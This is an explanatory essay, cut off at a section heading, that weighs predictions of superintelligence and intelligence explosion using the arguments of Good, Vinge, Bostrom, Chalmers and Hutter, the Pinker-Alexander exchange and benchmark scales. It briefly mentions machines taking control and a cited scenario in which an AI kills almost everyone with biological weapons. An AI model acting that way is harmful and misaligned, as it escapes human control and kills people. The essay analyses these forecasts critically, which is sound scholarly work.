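# The epistemic status of claims about superintelligence and the Singularity

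## What is being claimed, and what could support it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have predicted that people will build a superintelligent machine. Many of them expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems carry out the next round. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability produced by this process. The Singularity is the break in human history that writers on the subject expect such an explosion to cause.

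The epistemic status of a prediction is the strength and kind of support it has from evidence and argument. Assessing it requires knowing what is being predicted, and authors who use the terms "superintelligence" and "Singularity" often predict different things.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The expectation that machines will surpass humans predates the terms now used for it. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen through machines designing better machines, and in 1965 he called the process an "intelligence explosion".

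Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this proviso, including those in Chalmers's (2010) philosophical analysis of the argument, *The Singularity*, and Sandberg's (2009) review of definitions and growth models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological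 Singularity*, includes it, along with Good's forecast that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote his essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected this within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought progress would then speed up, because more intelligent entities would drive it and create still more intelligent ones. Vinge called this the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He acknowledged an earlier use of the word, which the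 mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. According to Ulam, John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later authors use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. The wording at the head of this section comes from his later book *Superintelligence*. Under the 1998 definition, the intellect may be a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, even though they do things that no individual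 can, because they are not intellects and perform worse than a single brain in many fields. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

A chess program that beats every human is not a superintelligence, since it excels in only one domain. The required margin over humans is less clear. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "much smarter". Chalmers set the margin by analogy, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a much higher standard than being somewhat better than the best human at everything, and evidence that machines will meet the lower standard is not automatically evidence that they will meet the higher one.

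### Four senses of "singularity"

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and complained that authors conflate them. Four of these meanings matter most for judging the predictions.

Many writers on AI use "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. Chalmers treats this as the word's core sense and applies it to Good's mechanism whether or not anything becomes infinite.

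Vinge's essay is the usual source for a second sense of "Singularity", a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated a modest version of this idea from a strong one. The modest version is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superintelligence would do requires being as intelligent as it is, just as knowing the computer Deep Blue's next move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who cannot name the move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. People who use the strong version also seldom mention that if nothing about the world after superintelligence is predictable, nobody can have grounds for saying that it will be dangerous or benign.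 Vinge himself did not keep to the strong version, since he went on to discuss how superhuman entities might treat people, by analogy with how people treat animals.

In mathematics a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers reports an argument of this shape that Yudkowsky made in 1996 and has since dropped. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely often. Sandberg discusses a more general form of the idea. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge and let it grow at the rate

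d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ,

where *g* is a positive constant and φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and *X* is finite at every date. If φ is above 1, even slightly, *X* reaches infinity at a definite date. With φ = 2 and a starting stock *X*₀, that date is *t* = 1/(*gX*₀).

According to Sandberg, few if any authors believe that real progress could become infinite, and Chalmers points out that known physics forbids it. A model that runs to infinity may still describe growth accurately until other factors take over. Critics who reject the Singularity because infinities are physically impossible have therefore refuted only the mathematical sense of the term, which hardly anybody defends as a literal forecast.

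The inventor Ray Kurzweil means something different by the term. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It culminates in a merger of human thinking with technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, though growth will look almost vertical to people without enhancement. In a question-and-answer page about the book, he dates the event to 2045 and defends the name by comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, so his merger sense also includes the horizon sense. The date depends on a threshold he chose, which is that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. An exponential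 curve has no special date of its own, and where it seems to bend upward depends on the scale of the graph.

These senses can conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That person contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that no such description is possible, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would by then have far outpaced the old curve. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for common ground and concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but still had to divide the accounts into two groups. In one group, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence; in the other, people become superintelligent by enhancing themselves, and overcome disease and ageing.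 Some people declared in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and whether they were right depends first on which of these things they meant.

### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Two papers from September 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Hinton, Bengio et al., 2026) uses the term for the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

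Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as fast, and the pace then stays there. Five years' worth of progress arrives in six months. Chan and his co-authors would call this an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would not, because capabilities are finite at every date and progress does not accelerate after the initial jump. Evidence that research could run ten times faster therefore gives very little support to the claim that capabilities could diverge. The reverse inference is safer, since a process heading to infinity must at some point fit any number of years' worth of progress into a month, but the process can look unremarkable for generations before then. In the equation above, with φ = 1.1 and initial growth of 5 per cent a year, infinity is 200 years away.

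Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish two milder conditions from the explosion. "R&D automatability" holds when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers at the same cost. Firms might still employ the humans, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it. "Self-sustaining acceleration" holds when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used to train models. Full automation does not guarantee this acceleration, since new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Even if progress is accelerating at one moment, it may not continue to infinity, because a bottleneck may later weaken the feedback. Their calibration tests for self-sustaining acceleration, so it does not establish whether an explosion in Chan's sense would occur.

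Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by cause. In a software explosion, AI-driven improvements to software are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. An "AI-technology" explosion also requires better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion requires AI-driven gains in chip production as well. Showing that software improvements are not enough on their own therefore rules out only the software explosion.

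### Kinds of support

The epistemic status of a claim is how well it is supported. A badly supported claim can still turn out true, and a person can be confident in a claim without having good support for it. When Good wrote "unquestionably", for example, he expressed his confidence but added no support for his claim.

Four kinds of support are used in this debate. A conceptual argument draws a conclusion from definitions and general premises, as Good's does. A measurement records what actual systems do, such as how long a task they can finish or how much faster researchers work with their help. A model combines assumptions, usually in equations, so that their consequences can be derived. Expert judgement is the opinion or stated probability of people who know the field. It can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down, so outsiders can check it only against the experts' track record.

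Sandberg thinks models are useful less for their predictions than for making modellers state their assumptions, which others can then vary to see how the result changes. He notes that economists modelling the growth of knowledge have often picked equations that exclude explosive growth, because they considered infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. A model that rules out an explosion by assumption is not evidence about whether one will happen, and neither is a model that produces one because someone simply set φ above 1.

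### Five kinds of claim

"The Singularity is coming" can contain at least five claims that need different kinds of support. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) asked separately whether people will create human-level AI this century, whether an intelligence explosion will follow, and what the consequences would be, but a finer division is more useful here.

The weakest claim is that superintelligence is possible. Conceptual argument can provide most of the support for it, with help from physics and biology. Chalmers, for instance, thinks it unlikely that human brains come close to the physical limits of information processing. Measurements of machines that outperform people at particular tasks lend some support, but they don't show whether one system could outperform people in virtually every domain.

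That people will build a superintelligence is a further claim, partly about engineering and partly about society. Vinge argued that competition makes it inevitable, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This is a generalisation about governments and firms, so the evidence for or against it has to come from history and politics. Chalmers is more guarded and predicts superintelligence only if there are no "defeaters" (disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention).

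The claim that superintelligence will come through self-improvement could be false even if people do build a superintelligence, because human researchers might get there by ordinary work or by one of Vinge's biological routes. To assess the claim, we need both a model that shows how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate and measurements of AI research that can indicate how strong it is.

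Dated forecasts have relied on extrapolated trends and expert judgement. Bostrom's 1998 paper, for example, combined a measured trend in hardware with an assumption about software. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁷ operations per second by counting neurons and synapses, and at 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the human retina. With processor speed doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. He assumed that suitable software would arrive at about the same time, but Chalmers objected that the bottleneck was software rather than hardware. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that probably nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that one should give some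 credence to each.

The last claim is that superintelligence will be dangerous. A machine's ability does not determine its goals or whether people can control it, so this claim needs premises that the other four do not supply. Early authors differed on the danger even when they agreed on other claims. Good and Vinge both believed in the intelligence explosion, but Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, while Vinge considered human extinction one possible result. Kurzweil calls the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian.

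Some of these claims entail others. If people will build a superintelligence by 2040, then they will build one, and it is possible to build one, so the dated claim can never be more probable than the undated one. But support for a weaker claim is not thereby support for a stronger one. A proof that superintelligence is possible would leave the year as uncertain as before.

### Valid arguments and true premises

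Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if any of its premises is false, and the conclusion of an invalid argument can still be true.

Good's passage contains a valid argument. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass humans at it. This conclusion follows from the definition and needs no experiment, but the definition does not show that anyone will ever build such a machine.

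The next step, from better design to an explosion, is not valid as it stands. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, without end, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. To reach an explosion, Good also needs the growth premise that each round of self-improvement makes the next one easier or larger, so that progress accelerates without added outside inputs. He also needs the machines, or the people in charge of them, to use the ability they have. Chalmers states this condition explicitly, writing that the sequence follows if every machine does what it is capable of.

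Adding such premises can make the argument valid, and the dispute is then about whether they are true. Chalmers says he sets out speculative arguments formally so that opponents can see exactly what they would have to deny and what would follow from denying it. A sceptic who finds a missing premise in Good's argument has shown only that the argument is incomplete. To conclude that there will be no explosion, the sceptic also needs an argument that the missing premise is false.

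All the other premises depend on the premise that different systems can have more or less intelligence. Anyone who calls one machine "better" than another, or "10 per cent more capable", assumes this. Chalmers acknowledges that his own argument depends on this assumption, and that someone might hold that no single property deserves to be called intelligence.

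## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep increasing

People who predict superintelligence say that machines will become more intelligent than humans, that their intelligence will rise faster and faster, and sometimes that it will end up thousands of times greater than ours. The first claim requires only that systems can be ranked by intelligence. The second also requires a scale with equal steps, so that this year's gain can be compared with last year's. The third requires a true zero as well. Temperature in degrees Celsius, for example, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, the freezing point of water. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10.

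### Three ways to rank intelligence

The broadest candidate comes from the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains how they turn this into a number. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over every environment it might face, with more weight on simpler environments:

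Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, which would make optimal decisions with unlimited computing power, has the highest score.

This measure can in principle rank anything that acts, including a person, a dog or a chess program, but nobody can calculate it because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The scores of humans and language models are therefore unknown. Program length also depends on the programming language, so two theorists who choose different languages give the environments different weights and may disagree about which of two agents scores higher. Since the score is an average, the agent with the higher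 score can still do worse in many environments.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists extract a general factor, *g*, from these correlations. In an open letter of autumn 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites studies that found a similar factor in rats, primates and birds, and also in comparisons between species.

IQ, a score built on *g*, ranks members of a population who take the same tests. Test designers set the average at 100 and derive the other scores from how rare a result is, so an IQ of 145 means that roughly one person in 700 does better. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning on this scale because no population is large enough for anyone to be that rare. Also, *g* need not be a single ability. If each test draws on a different selection from a large stock of small, independent abilities, any two tests will share some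 of them, and their scores will correlate.

For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a composite of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Systems released years apart have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, because old ones become too easy, so the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The usual statistical model for such a composite gives each system a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the expected score rises with *C* − *D*. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter (2026), consider this "benchmark stitching" a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities.

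The index ranks AI models on the kinds of task that people have made into benchmarks. A person can be placed on it only by taking the same tests. It also measures performance regardless of how the system achieved it. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to equating performance with intelligence, because training and prior knowledge can hide how well a system generalises. He proposes measuring how efficiently it acquires new skills. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay on the commentary blog Notes from the Circus, contrasts Chollet's definition with one that Bostrom has used, the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end. A system that needed millions of practice games to become a strong player could rank high by Bostrom's definition and low by Chollet's.

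Alexander argues that a single number describes the intelligence of AI systems well. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' benchmark scores. This is good evidence that one number summarises most of the difference between existing models, but weaker evidence about why. Training a larger model on more data usually improves most of its abilities at once, so scores would rise together even if those abilities had nothing else in common. People also differ from language models in ways that the models do not differ from one another, such as learning from fewer examples, so a scale that fits the models may not fit people. The commentator Richard Hanania has suggested that old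 arguments over *g* primed people to imagine a linear scale that extends across species and to machines.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

A machine might outperform people because it thinks better or only because it thinks faster. Hutter separates the two by considering what happens when one speeds up an agent, its environment, or both.

If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. A simulated society running a million times faster would seem no cleverer to its own members, who would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action but has less time to think about it, so its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, and an outsider will see better decisions, but the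 agent must wait longer, by its own clock, for new information. Hutter suspects that an agent can do only so much with a limited amount of information, though he finds this less clear than the limit on how much information a slow agent can use.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument from ever-faster doublings of computing speed describes what Hutter calls a speed explosion. It requires machines to think faster than the researchers they replace, but not better. Hutter thinks it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, because many AI algorithms find better answers when they can compute for longer. One practical test is whether extra time would close the gap. A good mathematician might need ten years for a proof that a better one finds in a year, but a mouse would not find it in a million years. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse,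 so a machine that thinks like a human, only much faster, does not obviously qualify.

If AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, intelligence cannot increase without limit on that measure. Hutter accepts that at face value this would make an intelligence explosion impossible, and he uses games to examine the inference. In tic-tac-toe a perfect strategy is easy to learn and nobody can play more intelligently than that, so a world that consisted of tic-tac-toe would have no room for superintelligence. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to its end, but that search is too large to carry out. Players can therefore keep approaching perfection without reaching it, and a world of chess might have a great deal of room for superintelligence.

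How far intelligence can rise above the human level depends on how close humans already are to the optimum, which nobody has measured. Hutter raises the possibility that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this and knows of no good argument for it, but does not rule it out. He also points out that a tiny difference in score could decide who survives a competition, as fractions of a second decide a race. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence, which they take to exceed the abilities of large human organisations, to the theoretical optimum. They add that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing, for example. Even AIXI has to learn which environment it is in from what it observes.

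### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He and Alexander already disagreed in 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a series of emails about whether bigger versions of the language model GPT-3 could eventually do all human intellectual work. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

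Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined Alexander's September 2026 challenge to a public debate about the dangers of AI and argued his case in writing. In a passage that Alexander quotes and answers, Pinker complains that doom scenarios depend on "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence" as a quantity of power, extrapolated from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. According to Pinker, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and what it can know about the world is limited by what it can observe and test. His November follow-up, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with an example of such a scenario. In the passage, taken from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

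In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who considers the idea of intelligence itself problematic and thinks that AI makers understand it too narrowly. Crane also holds that AI systems are just computers and lack the point of view that a mind must have. If he is right about minds, most forecasts of superintelligence are unaffected, because Bostrom's definition concerns performance and does not require consciousness.

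Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (December 2026) argues that, whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. Among other things, the essay criticizes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. School grades measure distance only if they mark points along one dimension, and they may instead mark a sequence of changes that human children happen to go through. GPT-3's blunders support this objection. It could write fluent paragraphs but, as Alexander recalls, failed to work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two, a combination not found in children of any school grade.

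Alexander replies that he does not need a theory of intelligence either. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will exceed human intelligence. He compares Pinker's objection to *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and others, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because everything is big in some ways and small in others. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though it may be unclear whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one.

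He also appeals to Pinker's record of predictions. Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures, and in 2023 that models would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. This record gives some support to the view that one factor underlies the models' abilities. If so, larger models should also improve at tasks nobody had in mind, and often they did. But Pinker could be wrong about how far language models would get and still be right that their abilities do not form a single quantity.

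Alexander's reply succeeds against anyone who denies that one system can be more intelligent than another, but he needs a further argument to get from there to superhuman machines. Each generation of machines could be better than the last while all of them stayed below some level of human ability, just as the endlessly improving machines of the previous section never became more than 21 per cent better than the first. Alexander answers that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off at any particular point, including just short of human level. This is a reason not to count on a ceiling below human level, but it doesn't rule one out.

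The comparison with the cruise ship has a similar limit. The ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger on every dimension. Today's AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, more like a snake, which can be much longer than a person but is never as tall. Size also has agreed units, such as tonnes and cubic metres, so we can say how many times larger the ship is. The parody therefore supports the phrase "more intelligent than a human" but not "a thousand times more intelligent".

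### Comparing one domain at a time

Even if Pinker is right that only comparisons within a domain make sense, one system can still rank above another overall if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. If GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, as Alexander says, it ranks higher without any single scale. Mathematicians call such an ordering partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as GPT-6 and an adult human, as long as each does some things better than the other.

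The claim that people will build a superintelligence is compatible with this restriction, since Bostrom's definition already refers to "virtually all domains of interest". But the restriction affects the date. If machines overtake humans at programming in one year, at mathematics in another and at running a company much later, superintelligence arrives only when they overtake humans in the last domain the definition counts. A forecast based on average performance could therefore be much too early. If humans score 100 in each of ten domains, a machine that scores 200 in six of them and 50 in the other four averages 140 but is still far behind humans in those four.

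Alexander expects this unevenness, which AI researchers call "spikiness", to be temporary. If AI keeps improving, he argues, it will eventually surpass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. This follows only if AI keeps improving in its weak domains, which a rising average does not guarantee. Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies here even if he is wrong about the scale. Genewein and colleagues list what AI runs had recently produced, mostly in fields where a computer can check the result. The list includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that software can verify, a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Finding out whether a drug works, by contrast, requires waiting to see how patients respond. Progress may therefore be much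 slower in some domains than in others, for the reason Hutter gives in discussing an agent that thinks faster than its information arrives.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, because it depends only on the ability to design better machines. A system could start the process while being very bad at poetry or diplomacy. AI research requires several abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the weakest could limit overall progress. But researchers can measure each ability without settling what intelligence is.

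Chalmers's margin, on which a machine is as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, does not survive in its original form because comparing the sizes of the two gaps requires a single scale with equal intervals. A version that needs no such scale is that the machine can solve important problems that no human could solve, given any amount of time. This keeps most of what the mouse comparison conveys, and one can look for examples of such problems.

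### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on several scales

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them scores of 125.8 and 150.0 on Epoch's index. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table shows the same advance in four ways. The second row is the number of times one minute must be doubled to reach the time horizon. The last row is 2 to the power of a quarter of the Epoch index, scaled so that GPT-4 is 1.

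| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 61-fold |
| Time horizon in doublings of one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 doublings |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points, or 19 per cent |
| 2^(index/4), with GPT-4 set at 1 | 1 | 66 | 66-fold |

GPT-5 is ahead in every row, but it looks slightly better in one and dozens of times better in another. The last row fits the benchmark results exactly as well as the original index does, provided that we convert the benchmark difficulties in the same way and let the expected score depend on the ratio of capability to difficulty instead of the difference. We therefore cannot tell from the test results whether GPT-5 is 19 per cent more capable than GPT-4 or 66 times as capable.

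Minutes are different because they have a real zero and a fixed unit, so GPT-5's horizon was literally 61 times as long. That doesn't mean GPT-5 was 61 times as intelligent, just as a person who can manage a two-month project isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one who can manage a one-month project. People who describe an AI as "orders of magnitude smarter" usually take a large multiple of something measurable, such as task length or computing power, and infer an equally large multiple of intelligence.

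The same choice affects whether growth is exponential. The horizon doubled about every five months between the two releases, and each doubling corresponds to roughly four points on the index. If both rates had been constant throughout, METR could have reported exponential growth and Epoch linear growth for the same history, though two models are too few to show that the rates were constant. Hutter shows that relabelling can even create a singularity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), its intelligence is 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 100 when *I* is 0.99, and it goes to infinity as *I* reaches 1. The program gets only slightly better at each step, and Hutter does not think the infinity would correspond to any real explosion.

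Forecasts that relate intelligence to resources have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, greater investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They say the resulting growth in capabilities could be linear, exponential or anything in between. The answer depends partly on the world and partly on what counts as a unit of capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has at least implicitly chosen a unit. Notes from the Circus quotes him as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The essay objects that "linearly increasing" means nothing unless intelligence can be measured in equal steps.

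The objection is correct, but part of Altman's claim can be stated without mentioning intelligence. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, then a value that rises exponentially with intelligence rises as a fixed power of resources, and a value that rises faster than exponentially eventually outgrows every fixed power of resources. The restated claim is about computing power and money. It could well be false, but its truth doesn't depend on the scale chosen for intelligence.

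Other conclusions also don't depend on the choice of scale. One is the date at which a system passes a given level, such as completing eight-hour tasks half the time. Another is the lag between two developers, if it is measured as the months the second takes to reach the level of the first. An "intelligence explosion" in GovAI's sense, years of progress compressed into months, is also independent of the scale because it compares dates. If the rate of improvement abruptly doubles, it doubles at the same moment on every smooth scale, whereas a gradual upward curve on one scale can be a straight line on another.

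A claim of gradual acceleration therefore needs a quantity whose unit is not arbitrary. Economists and AI researchers often use software efficiency, the amount of computation that a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that this amount has fallen about threefold a year for some tasks. If it starts to fall sixfold a year, researchers can conclude that efficiency gains have accelerated without having to define intelligence. Efficiency figures do not measure how much better the systems then become at medicine or diplomacy.

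## The philosophical argument that superintelligence will be built

Chalmers turned Good's passage into an argument with three numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument is:

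1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. Most people who predict a Singularity set much shorter deadlines. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

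The argument is valid, but someone who finds every premise plausible can still doubt the conclusion. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, AI+ has an 80 per cent chance of following it, and AI++ has an 80 per cent chance of following AI+, the chance that all three arrive in this way is only about 51 per cent.

### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be an unfavourable circumstance, such as a nuclear war, or a lack of motivation, as when people decide that superintelligence would be bad and forbid the research. Chalmers excludes some obstacles to superintelligence from this definition, because otherwise his conclusion would be the trivial truth that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If people are not clever enough to build a human-level machine,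 or if intelligence cannot go much higher than ours, then a premise is false even with the qualification about defeaters.

Shortages are harder to classify. Suppose the next machine needs more electricity than the world produces. If we say its designers have the capacity to build it but lack the resources, the shortage is a defeater. If we say they lack the capacity, a premise is false. Chalmers allows both descriptions and thinks the choice matters little for his purposes. It matters more to a forecaster, because counting more kinds of shortage as defeaters makes the conclusion more likely to be true but less useful for predicting what will happen.

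The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the argument and 26 commentaries on it. Chalmers counted about four that fully endorsed the Singularity, eleven that leaned towards it, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. Only three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail. The count is weak evidence about expert opinion, since people who write about the Singularity are not a random sample of experts.

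The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the mild sceptics, thought that a defeater was predictable. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), he wrote that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He combined it with Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which advanced civilisations may run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us are simulated. If superintelligence follows as reliably as the premises imply, he argued, it has probably arrived already, and we are probably living in a simulation created by superintelligent beings. They would have a reason to destroy us before we built something that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, to gather statistics at the end, and that an unobserved simulation would pose little danger to its makers. Prinz also suggested that people might destroy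 themselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental destruction or weapons. Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

Both sides of the exchange about simulations are guessing how superintelligent beings would behave, and nobody has evidence for either guess. The answer about ordinary catastrophes is logically sound, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on its qualification, since "Absent defeaters, there will be AI++" could be true even if a catastrophe were certain to come first.

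Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. People might lose interest in building AI+, or governments might ban it. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realised that successors would not be in their interest. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would try to prevent an intelligence explosion, they agreed that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is Vinge's argument from competition, and it is a judgement about politics. To conclude that people will build a superintelligence, we must add to Chalmers's argument the premise that no defeater will occur, which neither the philosophy of mind nor computer science can establish.

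### Human-level machines

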